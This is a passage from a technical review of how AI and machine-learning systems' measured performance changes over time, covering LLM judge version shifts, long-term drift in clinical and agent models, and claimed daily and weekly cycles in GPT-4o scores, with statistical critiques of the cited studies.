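The mix of applicants changed too. Software roles grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. Referrals supplied 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April, but 44% for those posted in August. The recordings included no information about the job or the candidate, so the analysis couldn't adjust for either change.

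The evidence also comes from only one agent at one firm. Every part of the deployment was under evaluation, so there was no comparison group, and Zhang and Esposito don't claim that the evaluation programme caused the improvement.

### LLM judges as raters

Replacing human reviewers with a language model makes scoring more uniform until the model changes. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient judge's average score was 219 points higher than the most severe judge's. Yet every judge's scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant offset doesn't affect correlation. A team that chose its judge by correlation alone wouldn't notice a difference in severity.

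The study included five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. A school that upgraded through both versions would see its students' scores rise and then fall, even if their writing stayed the same.

A common assumption is that newer judges are harsher. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested it with research proposals and three pairs of models whose weights they could freeze. The results differed in kind as well as direction:

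- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. This was mostly a shift in the average.
- **Gemma 3 to 4:** The new version was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so the overall average hardly moved.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

If a new judge shifts the average score, the team can correct for it by recalibrating the scores. If the new judge ranks the items in a different order, no conversion of the old scores will recover the new ones, so the team has to rescore the old outputs with the new judge or keep using the old judge. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score is unusable for that task. On a control chart, it would produce a step followed by an unusually steady line, which a team could easily mistake for a stable system.

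When Zhang and Yang gave the same two Mistral versions code reviews to score, the new version still distinguished good work from bad, so the earlier result doesn't show that it is a poor judge in general. Teams therefore need to test a judge on their own material.

The effects of rubric edits are just as hard to predict from their wording. Li gave an unchanged judge a stricter prompt, telling it to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when torn. Its average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical conversations, which should have reversed every verdict, but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases in one test and 32.2% in another.

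Closer agreement between judges doesn't prove that a rubric edit made the scores more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a language model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, the rewriting had no clear effect on either kind of agreement.

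### Checks that separate the instrument from the system

Two fixed sets help distinguish the possible causes. The current judge or raters rescore a set of old outputs, and the current system answers a set of test questions again.

| What changed | Old outputs, scored again | Test questions, answered again | Live scores for each type of conversation | Overall live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, judge or rubric | Moves | Moves | Moves | Moves |
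| System | Same | Moves | Moves | Moves |
| Mix of users | Same | Same | Same | Moves |

The table shows the typical pattern, ignoring noise. It applies when the sets include the kinds of conversation that the change affects and the types are narrow enough to capture the change in users. A team that records types can also recalculate the pass rate using the mix of types at launch. In the example of simple and hard conversations, this brings the rate from 85% back to 90%.

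#### Overlapping raters

Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of every batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. The comparison between raters is more precise when both score the same items. If A and B each grade 100 different conversations, the standard error of a ten-point gap between their pass rates is about 5 points. The standard error falls to 3 points if they grade the same 100 and B fails ten that A passes but otherwise agrees.

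#### Old outputs, scored again

Old outputs don't change, so a shift in their scores beyond noise must come from the scoring. Suppose the support team keeps 200 graded conversations from launch. A new judge version fails 12 that the old one passed and passes 2 that the old one failed. The pass rate on this set falls by five points, with a standard error of only 1.8 points because both versions scored the same conversations. If the live pass rate fell by five points in the same week, the judge is the likely cause.

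A small set is enough to detect a large shift. In Sunkavalli's tests, comparing two versions on 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. Calibrating on 100 human-scored essays removed, on average, the false 133-point decline between Sonnet versions, though any single correction was typically off by 6.6 points. After calibration, the judges still disagreed with the human scores on individual essays.

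The measured difference also depends on which outputs are scored. Zhang and Yang's main comparison set included proposals picked for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. The new Gemma version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on that set, but only 0.11 stricter on a broader pool, where the difference could have been chance. A set drawn only from easy passes and obvious failures could mislead a team in the same way.

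Li's method continuously rescores old outputs. In one setup, the judge rescored one of 200 human-labelled items after every five live ones, while a separate monitor tracked the live scores. Li simulated switching the judge from one Gemini model to another that was slightly more lenient on most criteria. The check detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 labelled items and one check per 20 live items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

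A slow check can also lead a team to blame the system when the judge has changed. When Li simulated a harsher judge with the smaller set, the live-score alarm usually went off long before the check did, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset. With the larger set and the stricter prompt, waiting for 300 items instead of 50 before assigning a cause cut wrong verdicts from 29 to 10 in 120 runs.

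The check can itself give false alarms. Li found that a common method, which repeats a 5% significance test after every new score, gave a false alarm on the first dataset in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. The human labels can also go out of date, so the team has to relabel the affected replies after a policy change such as the shorter refund window.

#### Pinned judge versions

Requesting a specific, dated version of a judge prevents the team from switching to a new one by accident. A judge that runs on a vendor's servers may still change, because, as Zhang and Yang note, a pinned version isn't the same as frozen weights. Teams that run an open-weight model themselves can keep using exactly the same files.

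Vendors also retire old versions. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Sonnet 4 after the model had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. A team that saves outputs and their original scores can still compare a replacement judge with the retired one.

#### An outcome that no rater scores

Zhang and Esposito compared their index with support tickets, which the reviewers had no part in creating. The firm began recording tickets consistently on 4 May. Because the number of interviews was growing, they measured interview-related tickets against tickets about general technical problems. Both kinds came from the same users through the same dashboard, so changes in overall traffic or record-keeping should affect them similarly.

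From May to mid-September, the number of interview-related tickets stayed roughly level, but it fell by about 10% a month relative to technical tickets and by about 7% a month relative to the estimated number of interviews.

This supports the rise in the adjusted index and makes it less likely that shared leniency between the two reviewers explains all of it. But the tickets are evidence only of the direction of the change, not its size, because most people who have a problem may never file one, and the new mix of applicants could have been more or less inclined to complain. The tickets also began too late to test whether critical failures really rose in April.

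## What evidence is there of sustained drift in one direction?

In long follow-up studies, models that nobody updates often lose accuracy, but some hold their level for years, and much of the recorded decline happened in a few bad periods. Many engineers make a stronger assumption, that a deployed model gets steadily worse until someone retrains it. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) also goes further than these studies support, stating without qualification that models degrade once deployed because real-world data diverges from the training data.

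### What can push a metric steadily one way

The most familiar cause of sustained drift is that the world changes after the training data is collected. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, measured such a change at an emergency department in Perth, Western Australia. Between 2018 and 2023, patients' average age rose by 1.7 years and repeat visits became more frequent. The mix of presenting complaints also differed sharply from 2016–17, when the training data ended. Given one visit from each period, a classifier could pick out the later one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

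A language model's knowledge also stops where its training data stops. *Is Your LLM Outdated* (2024) tested models on predicting events from successive periods. It reports significant declines for earlier models, and worse results for miniature versions than for full-sized ones. A support assistant that relies on such knowledge falls further behind with each product release. An assistant that looks up help articles can avoid this as long as someone keeps the articles current.

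Adversaries can cause a decline on purpose. Malware authors, for example, change their files to get past detectors. The security company Elastic trained nine versions of a malware classifier, each on all the files available up to a given month between March and November 2017, and tested each on files from the months that followed. Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline* reports that performance fell over time. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe a similar problem for agents, in which attackers learn an agent's limits from its responses, then write inputs that stay just inside them.

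A long-running agent can also decline because of what it stores. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents with frozen model weights become less reliable as their memory changes from session to session. The paper sorts the causes into compression, interference, revision and maintenance. For instance, a support agent that shortens its notes to save space might drop a detail that a returning customer needs. Its replies can stay well written, so a rubric that rewards fluent text could miss the decline. The benchmark uses generated timelines, so it shows that memory can cause decline, but not how fast agents decline in deployment.

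Decline over a long task is a different matter. *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026) analyses 10,664 agent runs and finds that success falls as tasks get longer. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, geometric decay fit best, meaning that each extra step multiplies the chance of success by the same fraction. In the other eight, success dropped at a threshold length, and strong models stayed near-perfect until they reached it.

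This doesn't cause drift in an agent that starts every task afresh, because a 10-step task is as hard in December as in June. But the agent's pass rate will fall if users bring longer tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 10-step task succeeds 90% of the time and a 15-step task 86%.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) reports degradation in 91% of cases, the best-known figure on model decay. NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software, used the figure in the title of a 2023 blog post, *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*.

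A "case" here was one dataset paired with one type of model. The 32 datasets covered weather in Basel, waiting times at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. Vela and colleagues paired each dataset with ridge regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network, which makes 128 cases, and 91% of those is 116 or 117. None of the models was a language model, and the deployments were simulated on historical data.

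For each pair, the researchers ran 20,000 of these simulations. In each, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on the preceding year and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They then compared the two errors:

$$E_{rel}(d) = \frac{MSE(t_0 + d)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

$MSE$ is the mean squared error, $t_0$ is the launch date and $d$ is the model's age in days. A ratio of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. How much this matters depends on how much of the variation in the outcome the model explained initially, which was between 70% and 90% for these models. If that variation stays the same, doubling the error reduces the share explained to 80% for a model that started at 90%, and to 40% for one that started at 70%.

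Vela and colleagues don't say how large a rise counted as degradation, so the 91% may include small ones. They also don't say how many pairs followed each of the patterns they describe:

- **Gradual:** The error rose no faster than a straight line.
- **Explosive:** The error shot up after a long period of good performance. One neural network worked well for a year before this happened, while ridge regression on the same data stayed accurate.
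- **Less predictable:** The gap between good and bad results changed markedly with age, even where the typical error stayed fairly low.
- **Periodic:** The error rose and fell, often over a year.

Only the gradual pattern resembles steady decay, and its examples include two models whose errors hardly changed for several years. The 91% figure therefore can't support a claim that most models decay steadily. The study also provides little evidence about how often live systems face abrupt changes, because the researchers deliberately chose datasets without them.

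*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI in pathology, warns that the 91% is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade, and calls degradation a risk rather than inevitable. Experiments in *Drift Happens* (2026), which compares image classifiers on dated yearbook photographs, support that caution. With one training cut-off, a large vision transformer fell from 91.0% accuracy to 70.7% on later photographs, but with another, a small convolutional network rose from 73.7% to 91.2%, evidently because the later photographs were easier for it.

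### What follow-up of clinical models found

Hospitals have some of the longest records, because patients' outcomes eventually show whether a prediction was right. Researchers usually judge models that predict patients' risk on discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a patient who had the outcome received a higher score than one who didn't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If an illness becomes half as common in every group of patients, a model can still rank them correctly while predicting twice as many cases as there are.

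Two of the studies below followed models in clinical use. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates for more than five million people to estimate their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unchanged systems at one large healthcare organisation.

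The others applied models to historical data. Williams and colleagues trained a model on 2016–17 emergency visits and tested it on each later quarter. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later US health surveys. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* compared Hong Kong models trained on single years from 2008 to 2017, all tested on 2018 patients.

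| Model | Span | Discrimination | Calibration or precision | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US veterans' risk score | Scores from 2016 to 2020 | Caught 48% of cases in both 2016 and 2020 | Precision fell from 18.2% to 14.2% | Level to 2018, then lower |
| Four live hospital systems | 18–24 months | AUROC fell by 0.02–0.07 | Calibration slope fell from about 1 to 0.69–0.89 | Gradual |
| Perth admissions model | 2018–2023 | AUROC 0.860 in training, 0.875 on average later | Calibration error rose from 0.012 to 0.047 | Worst in 2020–2022 |
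| US tooth-loss model | 2016–2024 | AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850 | Predicted total went from about right to 27% too high | Overall error dipped in 2020, then rose |
| Hong Kong mortality models | 1–10 years old | AUROC 0.878 for the newest, 0.852 for the oldest | Not compared | Best at five years old |

Discrimination declined little in most of these studies. Even a ten-year-old Hong Kong model had an AUROC less than 0.03 below that of the newest one. Calibration usually worsened more, so a team that tracks only AUROC could miss the decline that matters most for planning hospital beds.

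#### The veterans' score

Kolla and colleagues recalculated every score with the original formula, so the model didn't change. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, precision is the share who went on to have the outcome. Calculated from the paper's yearly counts, it was 18.2% in 2016, 18.7% in 2017, 18.4% in 2018, 15.7% in 2019 and 14.2% in 2020. A straight line through the five values falls by 1.1 percentage points a year, but precision was no lower in 2018 than in 2016.

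Most of the later fall reflects a rarer outcome, because

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{share of cases caught} \times \text{share of people with the outcome}}{\text{share of people flagged}}$$

The score always flagged about 10% of veterans, and it caught about 48% of cases in both 2016 and 2020. Between those years, the share of veterans with the outcome fell by 21%, from 3.76% to 2.97%, and precision fell by 22%. In the terms of the first section, the metric drifted mainly because the environment changed.

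Kolla and colleagues link the change to the COVID-19 pandemic. That explanation fits the 2020 scores better than the 2019 ones. The 2019 scores date from December, and most of the 90 days that followed, which ended in late March 2020, came before the pandemic disrupted US hospitals.

#### The four hospital systems

Kopanitsa's study is the best evidence here for gradual decline in live systems. Calibration worsened first. In the system that predicts deterioration on hospital wards, AUROC was 0.82 in validation, 0.81 in the first six months of use and 0.78 after that. The calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then 0.71 over the same periods. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low.

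The decline was associated with a growing share of missing or late inputs, such as recent vital signs and pending laboratory results. It was much more weakly associated with changes in patients' demographics. This suggests that monotonic drift can also occur when the data feed gets worse, even if the model and the patients stay much the same. Kopanitsa presents these links as associations, not proof of cause.

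Part of the reported loss may also have occurred at launch. AUROC fell by 0.02–0.07 from its level at validation, but by only 0.01–0.04 from its level in the first six months of use. The study has a single author, the systems are anonymous and the data are restricted, so outsiders can't easily check the monthly curves that the description "gradual" is based on.

#### The Perth model

The baseline matters even more for the Perth figures, because Williams and colleagues compare later calibration with calibration on the training data. A model predicts the average number of admissions in its training data almost exactly because it was fitted to those admissions. The average error in predicted beds was 0.04 a day in training and 7.42 a day later, but some of that gap would have appeared on any new data. Within the test period, the quarterly error ranged from 0.47 to 13.1 beds a day and was highest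 in the first quarter of 2022, during Western Australia's first major COVID-19 wave.

#### How representative the records are

*From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review of clinical prediction models, found that few researchers had tracked a model beyond 12 months. Worsening calibration over 12 to 36 months appeared common, though one study that followed patients for about three years reported stable calibration slopes.

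*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national survey in which only 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI tools after implementation in 2024, so many hospitals aren't checking for drift. It also describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose AUROC stayed near 0.70 for 19 weeks, varying between 0.66 and 0.74. Stable results like this may be less likely to be published than declines.

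### When averaging makes jumps look like a slope

The staged rollout in the first section looked like a steady decline, and an average over many systems can do the same. Suppose a company runs 50 support assistants, each with a 90% pass rate. Each week, a different one drops to 85% and stays there. The average pass rate then falls by 0.1 points a week for 50 weeks. In general, if every system eventually takes a step of size $\Delta$, the average shift is

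$$\bar{s}(t) = \Delta F(t)$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of systems that have taken the step by week $t$. The curve describes when systems fail, not how any one of them fails.

A median can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a gradual change across many systems look sudden. In the same example, the median stays at 90% until about week 25, when half of the assistants have dropped, and then falls to 85% almost at once. Vela and colleagues drew their curves from medians and other percentiles across many simulated deployments, so some of their "explosive" failures could reflect a slow rise in the share of deployments that had failed.

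Averaging by age can even turn a single event into a smooth curve. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a study of clinical models, measures what it calls an "aging effect". For each test year, the researchers compare a model trained that year with one trained a fixed number of years earlier:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{N - O}{N - 0.5}$$

$N$ and $O$ are the AUCs of the new and older models, both tested on the same year's data. The fraction is the share of the new model's advantage over guessing that the older model has lost. If the new model scores 0.80 and the older one 0.77, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%. Testing both on the same year's data is a good design because a year with unusually difficult patients affects both models.

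For each model age, the researchers then average this loss over all the test years, which can make a single step change look like accelerating decay. Suppose there are ten years of data and nothing changes except that the hospital switches to a new coding system at the start of year six. Every model trained before the switch loses 10% of its advantage when tested after it. For one-year-old models, only one of the nine comparisons spans the switch, so the average loss is 1.1%. It rises to 2.5% for two-year-old models, 4.3% at three years, 6.7% at four and 10% at five.

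The forgetting curves in *Drift Happens* also average over training dates at each age, so they could hide the same thing. Such curves help estimate how much a model of a given age typically loses. To learn how a particular model declined, a team needs to plot that model's own readings by calendar date.

### Frozen models and changing systems

Most of the evidence above concerns frozen models. Kopanitsa excluded systems that had been retrained or had their thresholds changed, which makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of the many deployments that people keep adjusting.

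The system around a frozen model can also change. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology algorithms at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group. Weekly runs fell to zero for two of them. In one case, staff had renamed a type of scan, and the software that sends images to the algorithms no longer recognised it. In the other, a change in technical architecture stopped the images from getting through. Testing either model on saved images would not have revealed the problem.

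There is less reason to expect a steady decline when people keep changing a system, because repairs and new versions can raise the metric as well as lower it. The job-interview agent in the previous section improved over five months, mostly in a few steps. A three-month series of GPT-4o readings (covered in the next section) showed no trend. Regular retraining doesn't guarantee stability, though. In Perth, the error in predicted beds rose over the six years for the retrained models too, but it stayed smaller than for the frozen model.

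### Simulated decline in agents

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) makes the most specific claims of steady decline in agents. Rath simulated 847 workflows in which several language-model agents work together on business automation, financial analysis and compliance monitoring. The agents' behaviour was modelled on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, so the results are projections, not field data.

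The study tracks an Agent Stability Index, which combines 12 measures, including consistency of answers, choice of tools, agreement between agents and how often a human has to step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability. Rath used the first 20 interactions of each workflow as its baseline and calculated the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions. The index fell below 0.85, the threshold for detectable drift, after a median of 73 interactions. The middle half of cases ranged from 52 to 114.

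The simulated decline also accelerated. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests that agents' outputs feed back into their later inputs, so that small errors compound. This is plausible, but a simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions. Rath offers the parameters on request instead of publishing them, so readers can't tell how much of the acceleration was built into the simulation.

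The widely repeated 42% is a relative fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%, or 36.7 percentage points. Rath compared systems with an index below 0.70 against systems above 0.85, over similar ranges of interactions, rather than the same workflows before and after drift. Since the index includes error patterns and human interventions, sorting by it tends to put the failing systems in one group. The 42% therefore reflects how badly the least stable simulated systems did and isn't an estimate of how much a typical agent loses.

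The paper's limitations section can also mislead readers about its evidence. It refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months, but the methods section describes only simulated workflows.

Marín and Chaudhary cite the 73 interactions and the 42% under the heading "Anchoring to observed data", though they acknowledge that Rath simulated the workflows. They use these figures to support a claim that agents without adaptive controls can cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations. Their other evidence is a two-week exercise with live agents that produced 11 case studies of failure. The people running it were trying to make the agents fail, so it can't show how quickly agents decline in ordinary use.

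## What evidence is there that performance oscillates?

There are good reasons to expect a deployed system's performance to oscillate, but little direct evidence that the performance of language models does. The main evidence is the three-month GPT-4o series mentioned in the previous section. The researchers who collected it reported daily and weekly cycles, but their published figures are close to what chance would produce.

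### Why performance might rise and fall

The people who use a system can change over the week. If the support assistant's share of hard conversations rises from 20% to 40% every weekend, its pass rate falls from 90% to 85%, as in the first section, and recovers on Monday. If traffic is equal every day, each weekly average is 88.6%, so the team's weekly chart doesn't show the swing.

Seasons can have the same effect over a year. An online shop gets more questions about returns in January, and a tax-software company gets its hardest questions just before the filing deadline. Vela and colleagues, cited in the previous section, found yearly cycles in some models' errors.

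Other conditions recur at irregular intervals. If the shop's discount tool fails during every sale, the pass rate drops each time and recovers afterwards. Operators can also create swings by correcting every random dip, as a later section explains.

#### Server load

The causes above act through what users ask. Server load could affect even a fixed test question that a team sends again and again.

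People use chatbots most during working hours on weekdays, so demand on a provider's servers has a daily and a weekly rhythm. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance and Its Implications* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) lists ways a provider could keep replies fast at busy times. It could shorten prompts, send some requests to a compressed copy of the model, or let the model choose from a smaller vocabulary. Each could make answers worse. Users in different time zones and routing between data centres would smooth out some of the effect.

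Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) denies that the company ever lowers its models' quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't cover OpenAI's models. The postmortem also describes how traffic management can lower quality by accident. In August 2025, a bug sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, and a routine load-balancing change then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour.

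Load can also change answers without any fault or decision by the provider. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains how. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and the batch size can change the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

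A rounding difference can change which word a model chooses when two words are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answered the same question twice. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The model always took the more likely word, so its two answers diverged from that point.

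Yuan and colleagues ran four small open models under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points (less than three questions) on a 30-question mathematics competition, but only 1.0 point on a set of 500 problems. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared on both sets.

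These experiments show that load can change a model's answers, but they don't show that it makes them worse. The gains and losses should largely cancel over many questions, but they might not on a single question, which is all the GPT-4o study used.

### Three months of the same physics question

Tschisgale and Wulff put a question from the German Physics Olympiad to GPT-4o ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. They used a single version of the model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, with the same prompt each time and a temperature of 1. A changing mix of users or questions therefore can't explain any pattern in the scores.

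The question gave four statements about how long two batteries could power two bulbs in different circuits, and only one was correct. GPT-4o earned a quarter of a mark for selecting the correct statement and another quarter for each false one it left out. Selecting the correct statement and one false one would score 0.75.

Tschisgale and Wulff collected 6,930 answers, with an average score of 0.632 and a standard deviation of 0.260. They averaged the scores in each batch of ten to get a series of 702 readings, nine of which were lost to a technical fault and replaced with the overall mean. They found no significant linear trend in the series (p = 0.303) and then looked for cycles.

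#### How Fourier analysis finds a cycle

Fourier analysis treats a series as a sum of sinusoids and estimates the size of each one. For a frequency of $f$ cycles per day, the analyst multiplies each reading's distance from the mean by a cosine and by a sine of that frequency, then averages the products:

$$a_f = \frac{2}{N}\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})\cos(2\pi f t), \qquad b_f = \frac{2}{N}\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})\sin(2\pi f t)$$

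The estimated amplitude is $\sqrt{a_f^2 + b_f^2}$. The products of the readings and the wave add up if the two rise and fall together, and mostly cancel otherwise. Because the method uses both a cosine and a sine, it finds the cycle wherever it starts.

A power spectrum plots the squared size of the wave at each frequency, so a regular cycle appears as a peak. Because noise never cancels perfectly, every frequency has some power even when the series contains no cycle.

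Tschisgale and Wulff used Welch's method, which splits the series into overlapping segments and averages their spectra. This makes the spectrum steadier but less detailed. Each segment had 175 readings, or about 22 days, which gave 88 frequencies about 0.046 cycles per day apart. The periods closest to one week at these frequencies are 7.3 days and 5.5 days. With a reading every three hours, the shortest cycle the method can resolve is six hours.

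#### Why a daily cycle might not peak at 24 hours

If performance follows the working day, the daily swing should be different at weekends. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces two new waves:

$$\cos(2\pi f_d t)\cos(2\pi f_w t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(2\pi(f_d - f_w)t\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\big(2\pi(f_d + f_w)t\big)$$

Here $f_d$ is one cycle per day and $f_w$ is one-seventh of a cycle per day, so the new waves have frequencies of 6/7 and 8/7 cycles per day, or periods of 28 and 21 hours. Engineers call them sidebands because they sit on either side of the daily frequency.

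Tschisgale and Wulff found six peaks that passed their test for significance:

| Period of the peak | Amplitude (score from 0 to 1) | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 days | 0.0159 | Weekly cycle |
| 5.5 days | 0.0145 | Weekly cycle, blurred |
| 30.9 hours | 0.0150 | Sideband expected at 28.0 hours |
| 21.0 hours | 0.0165 | Sideband expected at 21.0 hours |
| 9.6 hours | 0.0151 | Sideband of a 12-hour wave |
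| 8.6 hours | 0.0144 | Sideband of an 8-hour wave |

Together, these cycles reportedly explain 20.3% of the variance in the series and move the score by up to 0.139 from peak to trough. If this is correct, a researcher who tested the model only at times of the week when it scores well could seriously overestimate its ability.

### Could chance produce the same peaks?

The checks below are arithmetic on the published figures, not results from the paper.

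#### The number of frequencies

Tschisgale and Wulff set a threshold for each frequency by shuffling the readings 1,000 times, which destroys any pattern in time, and recalculating the spectrum after each shuffle. A frequency passed if its power in the real data exceeded its power in 95% of the shuffles.

The test applies a 5% threshold at each of 88 frequencies without correcting for the number of tests, the same problem as the dashboard of 20 metrics in the second section. Pure noise would pass at about four frequencies on average, and the actual data passed at six. If the frequencies were independent, noise would pass at six or more about 28% of the time. Neighbouring frequencies overlap in this method, so chance peaks can also come in pairs, like the ones at 7.3 and 5.5 days.

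A better test would take the highest peak anywhere in each shuffled spectrum and require an observed peak to exceed 95% of those. The highest peak in the study, at 21.0 hours, would probably fail, because standard approximations suggest that noise alone would produce a peak at least that high in roughly 40% of such series. The data and code are public, so other researchers can run the exact test.

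#### The 20.3%

A sinusoid of amplitude $A$ has a variance of $A^2/2$. For the six amplitudes in the table, these variances add up to 0.00070. The paper's percentage implies a variance of 0.00686 for the whole series, so the six cycles would explain about 10% of it, half the reported share.

The gap arises because the paper's calculation adds up the squared amplitudes without halving them. The error could instead be in the amplitudes. SciPy, which the study used, normally reports power that is already halved. If it did so here, the powers do add up to 20.3%, but the table's amplitudes are too small by a factor of about 1.4.

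Even then, the total includes noise, because the calculation selects the frequencies with unusually high power and doesn't subtract the power that noise adds to every frequency. Six noise peaks that only just passed the threshold would add up to about 18% by the same method, so we would expect six false peaks to give a figure near 20%.

#### The noise in ten answers

A more direct check is to ask how much the readings should vary if GPT-4o never changed. Individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the average of ten independent answers has a variance of

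$$\frac{0.26^2}{10} = 0.00676$$

The actual series has a variance of about 0.00686. Sampling noise alone would produce nearly all of it, leaving 1% to 3% for cycles, drift and everything else, depending on how one treats the nine replaced readings. A variance estimated from about 700 readings is typically off by 5%, so these figures are consistent with no change over time. They are hard to reconcile with real cycles making up 20% of the variance, but they don't rule out weaker ones.

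#### The fit to the predicted periods

The 21.0-hour peak matches its prediction closely, but other peaks do not. The one at 30.9 hours is almost two grid steps from the expected 28.0 hours. The paper places the sidebands of a 12-hour wave near 9.2 and 10.6 hours, but its own formula gives 11.2 and 12.9 hours, and the peak at 9.6 hours matches neither of those values.

The theory is also matched to the data so loosely that a peak at any frequency would appear to fit. Combining multiples of the daily and weekly frequencies can produce any multiple of one-seventh of a cycle per day, so every frequency lies within 0.071 cycles per day of one of those multiples. Tschisgale and Wulff accept a larger gap, 0.080 cycles per day, for the 30.9-hour peak.

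The lack of a 24-hour peak is another difficulty. A daily pattern would leave no such peak only if it averaged out over the week, for instance because the best hours on some days were the worst hours on others. The effect of heavy use during office hours wouldn't average out this way. Even if the daily swing disappeared completely at weekends, the 24-hour wave would be almost three times as large as either of its nearest sidebands.

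#### Server load as an explanation

Tschisgale and Wulff had no data on server load, so they inferred its role from the timing of the cycles. They acknowledge that this doesn't establish a cause. They suggest repeating the test on other providers' models and on a model that researchers run themselves, without other users. If load is responsible, the cycles should weaken or vanish on the researchers' own model. No replication or reply appears to have been published by early October 2026.

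In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) built agents that search simulated particle-collider data for signs of a new particle. During the same summer, they tested the version that used another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, on five days, including a weekend. Replies came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but performance didn't change significantly.

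The test provides evidence against a large weekend effect, though it can't exclude a small one. It covered only one weekend, and a few unusually good runs strongly influenced the main performance measure. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which Diefenbacher and colleagues considered normal variation.

### GardenBench: one run a day

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) took a broader approach, running about 100 everyday tests on models from seven providers. The tests include identifying birds from photographs, decoding ciphers, reading a transit map and finding a fact in a long text. A model gets one attempt at each test and passes only if its answer exactly matches the expected text. A full run costs less than $50, so the group can afford to repeat it daily and post the results on a public dashboard.

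The paper analyses runs from 17 to 31 August 2026, each scheduled for 2 a.m. Eastern time. Every model's score moved from day to day, and none showed a consistent rise or fall. Some models also swapped places in the order of scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 17 August but lower on 23 and 26 August, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5 took turns scoring higher from 24 August onwards.

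Cummins-Mburu and colleagues conclude that performance varies meaningfully from day to day. They suggest that changes by providers may be the cause, and they suspect that such a change caused a dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's score in July. But ordinary sampling noise could explain the swaps in August.

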